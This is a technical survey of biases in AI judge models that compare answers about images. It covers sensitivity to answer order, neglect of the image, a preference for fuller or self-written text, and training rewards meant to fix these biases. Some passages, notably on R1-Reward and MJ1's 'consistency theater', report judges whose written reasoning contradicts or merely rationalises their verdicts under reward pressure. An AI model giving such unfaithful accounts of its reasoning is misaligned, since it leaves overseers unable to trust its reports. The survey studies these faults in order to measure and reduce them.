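These models are built on a type of network called a transformer. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two of its components, causal attention and position encoding, as the reason the order of the answers matters. The transformer's other operations give the same result for a token wherever it appears.

In attention, each token draws information from other tokens. A causal mask limits each token to those that come before it, so the model processes Answer A without any information from Answer B, but can use Answer A when it processes Answer B. Swapping the answers therefore changes what the model computes for both.

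Position encoding gives the model each token's position. The most common kind, rotary encoding, tends to weaken attention between distant tokens, which favors the answer closest to the verdict, usually the second. Wang and colleagues found that causal attention, by contrast, generally favors earlier text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds a third factor, the connections that carry each token's own vector from layer to layer. In its analysis, the three together often give the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle.

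The architecture makes position bias possible but does not determine which answer benefits. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared text judges on summaries and counted the samples on which a judge's verdict changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently favored the second place on 794 of 908 such samples and the first place on one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second place, by 273 samples to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to even, at 68 to 38.

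Training data may account for some of these differences. In controlled experiments, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that models with position encoding could learn a bias toward either end of a sequence when the training data contained that bias. Models with a causal mask but no position encoding could learn only a bias toward the beginning. A judge could presumably learn to favor Answer A in the same way if most of its preference labels were "A". Most of this evidence comes from models that process only text, and the sources don't establish how much each cause contributes in a vision-language judge.

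Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, removes the order of the answers from the model's computation without any training. It lets the candidate answers attend to each other in both directions and assigns their positions by how strongly they attend to each other instead of by their order in the prompt. PINE raised text judges' accuracy on pairs of reasoning answers by 8 to 10 points, but it requires access to the model's internal computation, so users of a commercial model can't apply it themselves.

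### Balancing the order in training

The easiest remedy is to put the better answer first in half of the training pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did for R1-Reward. The log-odds model shows why this helps. If a judge can't tell two answers apart, its margin is zero, and its loss is lowest when the bonus equals log(q / (1 − q)), where q is now the share of training pairs with the better answer first. The best bonus is therefore log 4, or about 1.39, when that share is 80 percent, and zero when it is 50 percent.

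Balanced labels don't guarantee an unbiased judge. Early in training, MJ1 chose Response A about twice as often as Response B, even though each was the correct answer equally often. Reinforcement learning may be slow to correct such a preference, because GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every rollout picks the first answer.

### Penalizing inconsistent scores

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, put both orders of every pair in the same training batch for a text judge. They also added a penalty for disagreement between the two orders. If p₁ is the probability that an answer wins when it comes first and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second, then

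loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × (p₁ − p₂)²

For the example with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.45², or about 0.02. The prediction loss averages about 0.63 over the two orders, so the penalty increases the loss by only about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small to allow some difference between the places. In this example, most of the pressure against the bonus comes from training on both orders.

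The penalty measures only agreement between the two orders. It is zero whether the judge gives the better answer a probability of 0.9 in both orders or 0.1 in both. The prediction loss therefore has to train the judge to prefer the better answer.

### Asking in both orders

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and query it twice, once with the pair in each order. The simplest rule is to call a tie when the two verdicts differ. For Qwen3-VL-8B on Chang and colleagues' highly ranked images, that rule would leave 45 percent of pairs undecided. Their method, Swap-Pair, instead adds the log-odds from the two orders, which gives a winner unless the sum is exactly zero.

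Xu and colleagues average the two probabilities when they use their judge as a source of reward. For a single pair, averaging picks the same winner as adding the log-odds, because the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive. Averaging also gives two identical answers a probability of 0.5 each.

Both calculations need the probability of each verdict. Chang and colleagues read it from the first token the judge writes. If a judge writes a rationale first, the rationale usually determines the verdict before the judge writes the letter, so a developer would have to sample several rationales with the answers in each order to estimate how often each answer wins.

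The second query doubles the compute, but some pairs may not need it. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four text judges as they processed a pair in one order. The classifiers were better at predicting which verdicts would flip than methods that did not use the activations. A developer could run the second query only for pairs whose verdicts are predicted to flip, though this hasn't been shown to work for vision-language judges.

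Randomizing the order requires no extra computation. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.3 percent on image pairs when the better image was always on the left and 50.2 percent when it was always on the right. GenAI-Bench shuffles the images so that a preference for one side doesn't distort comparisons between models. Each verdict is still as biased, but over many pairs neither model benefits from its position.

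Better instructions can also reduce position bias. In the HPDv3 tests, giving the judges written criteria reduced the difference in scores between the two orders by only 2 to 4 points. Adding examples of human preferences, with reasons, reduced it from more than 30 points to about 9 or 10. Qwen3-VL-8B then scored 90.1 percent in the original order and 79.8 percent in the reversed order. If every pair had the same margin and the preferred image always came first in the original order, these scores would mean the margin rose from 0.85 to 1.79 and the bonus fell from 0.85 to 0.42. The examples would then have made the judge better at recognizing the preferred image and less sensitive to its position. The examples came from the same dataset's training pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on other material.

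### MJ1's consistency reward

Kumar and colleagues made consistency part of the reward when they trained MJ1 with reinforcement learning. MJ1 describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks those claims, and then evaluates and scores the responses. For each pair, the trainer samples 32 complete outputs at temperature 0.7, which allows some randomness.

The trainer then makes a swapped copy of each output. It swaps the two responses in the prompt and every reference to them in the descriptions, claims and checks. It deletes the original evaluation and scores, and the model writes new ones at temperature 0. If the model preferred Response A before the swap, it should now prefer Response B, which is the same response under a new label.

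The total reward has three parts:

reward = format (up to 0.2) + correctness (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)

The consistency reward is 1 if the preferred letter changes after the swap, as it should. An output without readable scores earns nothing at all. For a well-formatted output, there are four possibilities:

| Original verdict | Verdict after the swap | Reward for the original output |
|---|---|---|
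| Right | Right | 2.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 |

The 32 original outputs and their 32 swapped copies form a single group of 64. The trainer does not divide their advantages by the standard deviation.

Pooling matters most for a judge that always picks the first response. Suppose the better response comes first in the original order, so all 32 original verdicts are right and all 32 swapped verdicts are wrong. The original verdicts each earn 1.2, so they would all have an advantage of zero if they were grouped alone. If the trainer scores the swapped verdicts by the same rule, they each earn 0.2 and the mean for the pooled group is 0.7. The swapped verdicts then have an advantage of −0.5, which discourages the model from picking the first response when it is the worse one.

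When the better response comes second, a judge with an extreme preference for the first response gets all 32 originals wrong, and the trainer skips the pair. Kumar and colleagues added that rule so that the model couldn't earn reward through formatting alone. As a result, the judge can learn to correct its preference only from pairs in which the better response comes first.

With the consistency reward, the choices in each training batch went from about two to one in favor of Response A to nearly equal. This is a large change, since a two-to-one ratio on balanced labels corresponds to an order gap of about 33 points. But equal totals don't show that individual verdicts are stable, because a judge guessing at random would also pick each position about half the time. The paper gives no accuracy for a version trained without the consistency reward, so it is unclear how much of MJ1's 18.5-point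 gain on MMRB2 came from that reward.

The swap also tests only the last part of the output. Suppose the model processes the second response less thoroughly and misses an error in it. When the trainer swaps the references, the incomplete list of claims moves with that response, and the new evaluation can match the old one exactly. If the model had received the responses in the other order from the start, it might have found the error and reached a different verdict. Querying the finished judge from scratch in both orders would detect this.

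A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. In the park example, a judge that picks the invented name in both orders has a flip rate of zero on that pair and shows no preference for either position. Its content margin favors the wrong answer, so adding the log-odds from the two orders still favors that answer. MJ1's reward has the same limitation, since an output that is wrong in both orders earns 1.2, the same as one that is right in the original order but wrong after the responses are swapped. *J1*, an earlier method for text judges, avoids this by giving its consistency reward only when the verdict is correct in both orders.

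## Verdicts that follow the wording and neglect the image

A reliable judge's verdict should depend on the image and not on the order of the answers. If the better answer depends on what the image shows, the judge should make more mistakes when the image is removed.

Zou and colleagues measured this with the image reliance score, which is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy on the same pairs without it. The table gives percent accuracy for six judges.

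| Judge | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |

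Removing the image lowered the judges' scores by less than 3 points on the first benchmark and by at most about 4 on the second. Two judges scored slightly higher on the first benchmark without the image. With only the text, GPT-4o still agreed with the human preference on nearly two thirds of that benchmark's pairs, so the wording alone predicts many of the labels.

Adding the image can change many individual verdicts and still leave the score near zero. If it changes 20 verdicts out of 100, correcting 11 and spoiling 9, the score is only 2 points. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, saw changes cancel like this in a related task. Thirteen models labeled how literally a sentence used a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", with instructions to ignore any picture. Attaching a picture of the correct reading changed 20.5 percent of the labels, and a picture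 of the wrong reading changed 19.4 percent, but agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7 and 54.7 percent. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37 percent of the changes were toward the reading shown.

### Informativeness bias

Without the image, a judge can still tell which answer offers more detail. By informativeness, Zou and colleagues mean how much an answer adds to the bare minimum, for example through background facts or explanations. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone, then compared each judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs:

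informativeness bias = accuracy when people prefer the fuller answer − accuracy when people prefer the other answer

On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o was right on 85.3 percent of the first group and 26.3 percent of the second, a bias of 59.0 points. The fuller answer was the wrong choice in 32 percent of the pairs, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy was

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66.4 percent

If the fuller answer were wrong in half the pairs, its accuracy would be

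0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 = 55.8 percent

The benchmark does not reveal a judge's bias toward fuller answers because people usually preferred those answers too. A judge that always picked the fuller answer, without using the image or checking any facts, would score 68 percent on the original pairs, slightly more than GPT-4o did.

The same figures show that correctness had little effect on GPT-4o's choices. It picked the fuller answer in 85.3 percent of the pairs where that answer was right and in 73.7 percent of those where it was wrong, a difference of 11.6 percentage points.

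GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, so the grouping may partly reflect its own preferences and exaggerate its measured bias. But the other judges showed the bias too, at 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Errors in more informative answers may also be harder to spot, which could explain some of the gap.

Zou and colleagues found that the image helped more on pairs where the fuller answer was wrong, and that removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. These two results are arithmetically the same, because the increase in bias equals the difference between the two groups' image reliance scores. The overall image reliance score can therefore understate the image's effect. Suppose a judge has an overall score of 1 point and the groups' scores differ by 18.6 points. If the fuller answer is wrong in 32 percent of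 pairs, the image raises accuracy by about 13.6 points on those pairs and lowers it by about 5 points on the rest. The image does affect this judge's verdicts, but partly by making it choose the fuller answer less often, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Fuller answers are usually longer, so informativeness bias could just be length bias. Zou and colleagues measured length bias the same way, as accuracy when people prefer the longer answer minus accuracy when they prefer the shorter one. For GPT-4o it was 32.9 points. When they kept only pairs whose answers were nearly equal in length, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and from 58.6 to 45.5 on VL-RewardBench. The four judges they tested this way still had informativeness biases of between 26.0 and 45.5 points.

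Most of the bias is therefore independent of length. The researchers also call informativeness the root cause of length bias, but this test can't establish that, because it would take pairs of equally informative answers with different lengths. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran a test close to that and found that judges often preferred a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning. In the five judges they tested, this bias was stronger than position bias. Judges thus seem to favor longer or wordier answers even when the extra words add no information.

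### Text shortcuts in the training data

One proposed cause is that a judge can learn to predict its training labels from the text alone, much as the caption scorer described earlier apparently learned to recognize the writer.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested this with scalar reward models built on InternVL2-8B. They trained a separate model on each of three preference datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V), then tested each model on new pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from the other two.

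Images had little effect on accuracy when a model was trained and tested on the same dataset. Models that had no images in training or testing were only 1.2 points less accurate on average than models that had them in both. On POVID, the text-only model scored 99.5 percent. Models trained with images lost only 2.8 points when tested without them.

The models did much worse on the other datasets. Average accuracy for those trained with images fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent, and a model trained on POVID scored as low as 47.8 percent, slightly below chance. Li and colleagues also split the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only model judged them correctly. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong, which suggests that they had learned many of the same shortcuts.

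POVID shows how such a shortcut can arise. Its builders created rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into correct ones, and the insertions often describe things the question did not ask about. A model can learn to reject answers that contain irrelevant description. The text-only models stayed almost as accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so length was not the main clue.

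All three datasets have also supplied training pairs for judges. LLaVA-Critic used VLFeedback and RLHF-V, and R1-Reward used POVID. But Li and colleagues tested only scalar models, and a judge that writes a rationale may learn different shortcuts.

One remedy trains a text-only model alongside the reward model and gives more weight to pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. This raised the reward model's average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent. The pairs given more weight are the most likely to require the image, but they probably also include a higher share of mislabeled pairs.

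### Attention to the image as the rationale grows

The other proposed cause is the rationale. If a judge writes it before the verdict, the image has little weight by the time the judge gets to the verdict. The attention weights behind each new token add up to 1, so researchers can measure the image's share. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) and *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) both found that this share falls as a model's reasoning gets longer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern on four benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own text rose.

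Some of this decline occurs because reasoning adds text tokens. If a prompt has 500 image tokens and 500 text tokens, and the model weights all tokens equally, the image gets half of the attention at the start and a quarter after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Low attention to the image at the end also doesn't prove that information from it is lost, because the rationale may already describe what matters.

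Changing the image while a model is reasoning gives more direct evidence that models can neglect it. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar image with a different correct answer. They also added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's text. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when it had the second image from the start, but only 34.1 percent after the swap.

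Accuracy recovered to 85.4 percent when a new user message asked the model to look again. The model could still read the new image after long reasoning, but writing that it was checking the image did not make it do so. Versions trained to reason at length were much more vulnerable. The swap lowered accuracy by 48.3 points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B and by 17.9 points for the ordinary version. These models were solving problems, not judging answers, but the result is a reason to doubt that a judge has checked the image just because it writes that it has.

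### MJ1's verification chain

MJ1 describes the images at the start of its output, when attention to them is highest. Kumar and colleagues divide the output into five steps:

1. The judge writes observations about each image in the question and the responses.
2. It lists the checkable claims in each response.
3. It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its observations.
4. It evaluates both responses against criteria for the task, such as visual understanding and accuracy.
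5. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

In the park example, the observations should include that the bench has no visible inscription. Answer B's claim that the park's name is inscribed there would then fail the check, and the answer should lose points for accuracy.

The third step, however, compares one piece of text with another. If the observations mention only a park and a bench, they neither support nor contradict the inscription, and the judge has to guess or return to the image. The model has also read both answers before it describes the image, so a false claim in an answer can influence the observations that should test it.

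Kumar and colleagues tried the prompt on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B before any training, using 500 pairs from each of two MMRB2 tasks. It raised accuracy from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on the image editing task and from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on the reasoning task, compared with a prompt for open-ended reasoning. The gain on the reasoning task amounts to eight or nine pairs and could be due to chance. In the results reported earlier, the same model scored 57.3 percent on the full set of 1,000 reasoning pairs. Prompting alone therefore accounts for little of the 18.5 points that MJ1 gained over its starting model.

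The researchers then tested whether the chain depends on the images. They gave the untrained model the correct images, images shuffled between pairs, or a blank gray square. Accuracy was close to chance with the shuffled images and the blank square. They also measured how often the model kept its preference when they swapped the order of the responses, a consistency that MJ1's training rewards. Consistency was highest with the correct images and lowest with the shuffled ones.

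Kumar and colleagues attribute the low result for shuffled images to the second and third steps. Given a blank square, the model invents observations, which may happen to agree with the claims. Given the wrong image, it describes that image accurately, so its observations conflict with both responses' claims.

The tests are not comparable, so the fall to near chance does not establish that judges rely on images far more than Zou and colleagues found. In MMRB2's editing task, the responses are themselves images, so a judge without them has almost nothing to compare.

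The shuffled-image test also doesn't show how MJ1 behaves after training. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training could produce "consistency theater", in which the judge writes observations that fit its verdict but don't depend on the image. They think this is unlikely because the judge has to write its observations before its verdict, but they don't rule it out. Repeating the test on the trained judge would be an obvious check.

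### MM-JudgeBias

Lee and colleagues tested 26 models by changing the question, the image or both. Their benchmark has 1,804 samples drawn from 29 existing benchmarks. The judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10, before and after the change, so the results apply only indirectly to pairwise judging.

Five of the nine changes should lower the score: replacing the image with a black one, deleting the question, doing both, substituting an unrelated question, and substituting an unrelated image. The other four should not change it: adding a caption to the question, attaching an irrelevant image to a text-only task, altering the image without changing its meaning, and printing words from the question on the image.

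Let y be the original score and ŷ the score after the change. For the first five changes, the measure is the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop:

Bias-Deviation = (y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

A rise in score counts as zero. If an answer goes from 9 to 3, the result is 6/8, or 0.75. For the other four changes, the measure is

Bias-Conformity = 1 − |y − ŷ| / (largest possible change from y)

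An answer that goes from 9 to 7 gets 1 − 2/8, which is also 0.75. Higher is better on both measures. The table shows averages for some of the judges. Only the first three changes should lower the score.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question | Altered image, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.889 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.842 |
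| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without reasoning | 0.336 | 0.622 | 1.000 | 0.870 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.958 | 0.869 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 | 0.931 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 | 0.835 |

Nearly all the judges lowered their scores sharply when the question did not fit the answer, a mismatch that can be detected from the text alone. They lowered them much less when the image did not fit. With a black image, GPT-5.1 would lower a score of 9 by only about 1.5 points on average. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, so such judges do not inevitably neglect the image.

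When the image is black, it is unclear what score an answer deserves, because the judge has no evidence that the answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore let three judges decline to give a score, which they did on 6.5 to 26.1 percent of the samples. On the rest, their average over all nine changes was slightly lower than before, so the lack of that option did not cause the poor results. Using an unrelated image avoids the problem but is an easy test, since a judge that notices a chart has replaced a photograph may still miss a false detail about the correct photograph.

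The results only partly fit the idea that long reasoning weakens the influence of the image. Lee and colleagues compared versions of six models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning made five of the six more sensitive to a black image. Sensitivity to an unrelated image improved in two models, changed very little in two, and got clearly worse in the two Qwen3-VL models, falling from 0.648 to 0.476 in the 30-billion-parameter version. The way a model learned to reason may matter more than the length of its reasoning.

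Telling the judge to examine the question, image and answer separately before scoring helped somewhat. It raised the nine-change average from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, but hardly changed it for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

### Preference for a judge's own model family

Wording can also influence a judge by resembling the judge's own. A language model gives high probability to its typical phrasing, and earlier work on text judges found that they tend to overrate high-probability text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for this in image captions. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Every model then scored all the captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

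A model that rates its own captions highly may simply write good captions. To correct for this, Koyama and colleagues first standardized each judge's average scores, so that lenient and strict judges became comparable. Then, for each model's captions, they standardized the scores across the 12 judges. A judge's resulting score for its own captions, which they call the philautia score, is how many standard deviations its rating lies above the average from all the judges.

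All 12 philautia scores were positive, with and without the reference captions. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,096 times. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score, about 3.0. GPT-4o scored 0.55 with references and 1.08 without them.

With 12 judges, the largest possible score is √11, or about 3.32. A judge reaches it when the other 11 agree exactly and it differs from them by any amount, so the scores don't show how many points of favoritism a judge adds. InternVL2.5-8B's score shows that it stood out from judges that largely agreed, but doesn't show that it overrated its captions by a wide margin.

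In one example, the bias outweighed what the image showed. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not there. Most judges scored this caption lower than usual, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.0, well above its average of 0.76 for its own captions.

The evidence for favoritism within a model family is weaker. Four models built on Qwen language models gave each other 12 ratings, nine of which were above average. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 7 percent of the time. LLaVA-1.5 rated two of its successors 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations above average. Those successors inherited parts of its training data and design, which could explain the preference, but Koyama and colleagues did not test this.

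Their remedy is an ensemble called Pomms, which combines several judges' scores using weights fitted to human ratings of captions. A version with five models had a philautia score of 0.15. One of the five, InternVL2.5-8B, rated its own captions 3.03 standard deviations above average, but the ensemble rated them only 0.34 above.

The combination did not consistently agree better with people than GPT-4o alone. Its correlation with one set of human ratings was 56.4 out of a perfect 100, compared with 56.1 for GPT-4o. With another set, it was 59.0, compared with GPT-4o's 61.5. A version with three models did better than GPT-4o on both sets and had a philautia score of 0.45. Combining models also requires running each one on every caption. The study did not test longer answers or pairwise verdicts. If the preference carries over to pairs, a model used to compare its own family with rivals will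 probably show some favoritism.

### Whether a low score shows that the judge ignored the image

Changing one detail of the image is a more precise test than removing the image, which takes away everything at once. Suppose a chart has a bar at 40 and a written solution says the bar is at 55. The judge should reject the solution. If researchers then redraw the bar at 55 and leave the text alone, the judge should accept it. A judge that gives the same verdict both times appears to be ignoring the chart.

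Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, argued that this conclusion doesn't follow. The judge may have used the image but failed to perceive the change. They define

grounding score = rate of verdict changes after an edit that reverses the truth − rate of verdict changes after an edit that does not

They also run a detection test on the original image, which measures how often the judge scores a correct solution above a copy with one false visual detail. This test requires the judge to read only the original image, while the grounding score also requires it to read the edited one.

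Their argument assumes that the image affects the verdict only through the value the judge reads, such as the height of the bar, and whether that value matches the text. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge reads the original correctly, p₂ the probability that it reads the edited image correctly, and n the rate at which a harmless edit changes the verdict. If the true and false details are equally plausible from the text alone, and the judge doesn't happen to misread the original as the false value, then

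detection rate = p₁

grounding score = p₂ − n

and therefore

p₁ − p₂ = detection rate − grounding score − n

The left side of the formula is how much less often the judge reads the edited image correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.50 on detection and 0.20 on grounding, a gap of 0.30, and n was about 0.04. By the formula, about 0.26 of that gap came from failures to register the edit.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. The detection rate was at least as high as the grounding score in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, including all 18 on the two larger datasets. In six combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20, but the judge detected the false detail more than half the time, which is better than a judge without the image should do. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on science questions, which had a detection rate of 1.00 but a grounding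 score of 0.00, so someone who saw only the grounding score would discard it.

That example is hard to interpret. The dataset had only 22 items, and a later experiment by the same researchers showed that the judges' scores on it sometimes moved without crossing the threshold for accepting a solution. A judge may therefore have detected the edit but adjusted its score too little to change the verdict. The researchers also expected larger edits to change more verdicts, but three of the four judges tested showed no such pattern.

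The objection is also limited because Khanbayov and Kurban define a reading as the value that the verdict uses, whatever the model may have encoded. If a judge perceives the new bar but gives more weight to the text, their theory treats this the same as a failure to perceive the bar. A high detection rate therefore shows that a judge doesn't ignore the image altogether, but the judge may still give the image too little weight.

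Other work suggests this happens often. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that models had encoded the relevant visual information even when their answers followed a language bias. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error in judges. They altered only the visual details in correct answers and had judges compare each original with its altered copy. When a judge chose wrongly, they asked it about the detail directly.

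Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong answer on 30.5 percent of the pairs. This total includes 14.0 percent where it also got the direct question wrong and 16.4 percent where it got the direct question right. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a trained judge, the corresponding shares were 9.4 and 14.1 percent. So perception failures account for somewhat less than half of the errors, though some correct answers to the direct question may have been lucky guesses. A later section covers judges that contradict their own answers in this way.

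Park and colleagues then used such altered answers for training. For each correct answer, they made one copy with false visual details and another that also had faulty reasoning. They rewarded Flex-Judge for ranking the three in that order. Its error rate fell from 23.5 to 14.3 percent, and both kinds of error became less common. The test used the same sort of alteration as the training, so the improvement on naturally occurring errors may be smaller.

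Khanbayov and Kurban's main argument doesn't explain the results of Zou and colleagues, because a judge will almost certainly notice that the whole image is missing. Khanbayov and Kurban also criticize tests with blank images, because a changed verdict may show only that the judge noticed the missing image. Four commercial judges changed their verdicts on 77 percent of items when the image was made blank and on 57 percent when it was replaced with an unrelated one. Four open models changed theirs less often for a blank image (24 percent) than for an unrelated one (41 percent).

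A judge's verdict should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, but stability alone can be misleading. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GridWM-Judge to test both stability and sensitivity to relevant changes. Each item shows a single path of an agent through a small grid world, and the model judges whether the agent succeeded, without a second answer to compare. The verdict should stay the same when the frames have a different layout and change when a different event makes the agent fail.

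GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both layouts every time because it nearly always answered "failure", and it accepted only 6 percent of the successful trajectories. Gemini 3 Flash was less consistent, scoring 0.71 out of 1, but it separated successes from matching failures in 67 percent of cases.

A further test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that difficulty reading images explains many of these errors, but not all. When they replaced the pictures in 98 matched cases with symbolic descriptions of the grid, GPT-5.4 told success from failure in 76.5 percent of cases, up from 46.9 percent with pictures.

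## Written reasoning that does not determine the verdict

A judge's verdict may not depend on the rationale it writes beforehand, even though the rationale appears to explain the choice. The rationale may support one answer while the verdict names the other. The judge may compare surface features such as length and formatting in its rationale without checking any facts. Or it may write the rationale to justify a choice it has in effect already made.

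The table shows how each fault could look in the park example, where the judge correctly chooses Answer A, and what evidence would establish the fault.

| Fault | Rationale before the verdict "A" | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | The inscription gives the park's name, so Answer B is better | Comparing the rationale's conclusion with the verdict |
| Surface comparison | Answer A is shorter and clearer | Comparing the rationale with the reasons careful human raters give |
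| Rationalization | The bench has no inscription, so Answer A is better (but the judge chose A because it came first) | Changing an irrelevant detail, or the rationale itself, and measuring the effect |

A benchmark would count all three outputs as correct. Rationalization is the hardest fault to detect, because the text may be flawless.

### Why a reward for the verdict permits all three

If only the verdict earns reward, GRPO reinforces a rollout that argues for the wrong answer but picks the right one as much as a rollout with sound reasoning and the same verdict. This reinforces the argument for the wrong answer along with the correct verdict.

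With two options, lucky guesses are common. Suppose a judge reasons soundly in a share s of its rollouts, and is then always right, but guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, and the share of its rewarded rollouts that are guesses is

((1 − s)/2) / (s + (1 − s)/2) = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

When s is 0.6, the judge is right 80 percent of the time and a quarter of its rewarded rollouts are guesses. On math problems where a guess is right 1 percent of the time, guesses would make up less than 1 percent of rewarded rollouts.

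Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found a similar contrast in text models. They counted a judge's critique as flawed if it overlapped too little with a human rater's critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the correct verdict, its critique was still flawed 26 percent of the time. For one 7-billion-parameter judge, the rate was 44 percent. But when models solved math problems, they rarely gave correct answers with invalid reasoning.

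GRPO should still make guessing less common when guesses are less accurate than sound reasoning. In a group of eight rollouts, suppose four reach the right verdict through sound reasoning and four are guesses, two of them right. The two lucky guesses get an advantage of +0.58, the same as the sound rollouts, but the two unlucky ones get −1.73, so the guesses average −0.58. The pressure against guessing is much weaker when a shortcut is nearly as accurate as checking the image. On the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, always choosing the fuller answer would be right 68 percent of the time. If examining the image raised that to 75 percent, the average reward per rollout would rise by only 0.07.

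One response is to ask the judge for more verdicts. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of generated videos that chooses the first video, the second or a tie, both overall and for each of several aspects of quality. With three aspects, the judge gives four verdicts, which have 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, so a random guess gets them all right once in 81 tries instead of once in three. But the reward gives partial credit for each correct verdict, so random guesses still earn a third of the maximum on average. The method also needs a label for every aspect.

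### R1-Reward's consistency reward

The most direct evidence that a vision-language judge's verdict can contradict its reasoning comes from R1-Reward's reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues frequently saw the judge conclude that Response 2 was better and then give the verdict "1". They attribute this to scoring only the result, which can train the judge to give verdicts that don't follow from its reasoning. They warn that the judge could eventually write repetitive text or random noise instead of a rationale.

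Their remedy is a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that checks whether the rationale and verdict agree. The reward is

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

where each term on the right is 1 or 0. For a well-formatted output, the possibilities are as follows.

| Verdict | Agrees with rationale | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 |
| Right | No | 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
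| Wrong | Yes or no | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

The judge gets no reward for consistency when its verdict is wrong. If consistency were a separate bonus of 0.5, a wrong verdict would score 1.0 with a matching rationale and 0.5 with a mismatched one. On a pair that the judge always gets wrong, training would then strengthen coherent arguments for the wrong answer. Multiplying the consistency reward by the reward for a correct verdict prevents this, but it also means that a sound rationale followed by the wrong letter scores no higher than a bad rationale.

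The formula doesn't always discourage mismatches, because training reinforces any rollout that scores above the batch average. Suppose every rollout is well formatted, a fraction *a* of the verdicts are right, and nine in ten of the right verdicts match their rationales. The average reward is then 0.5 + 1.45*a*. A rollout with the right verdict but a mismatched rationale scores 1.5, which is above the average when *a* is below 69 percent. Training then reinforces the mismatch, although less strongly than it reinforces a right verdict with a matching rationale.

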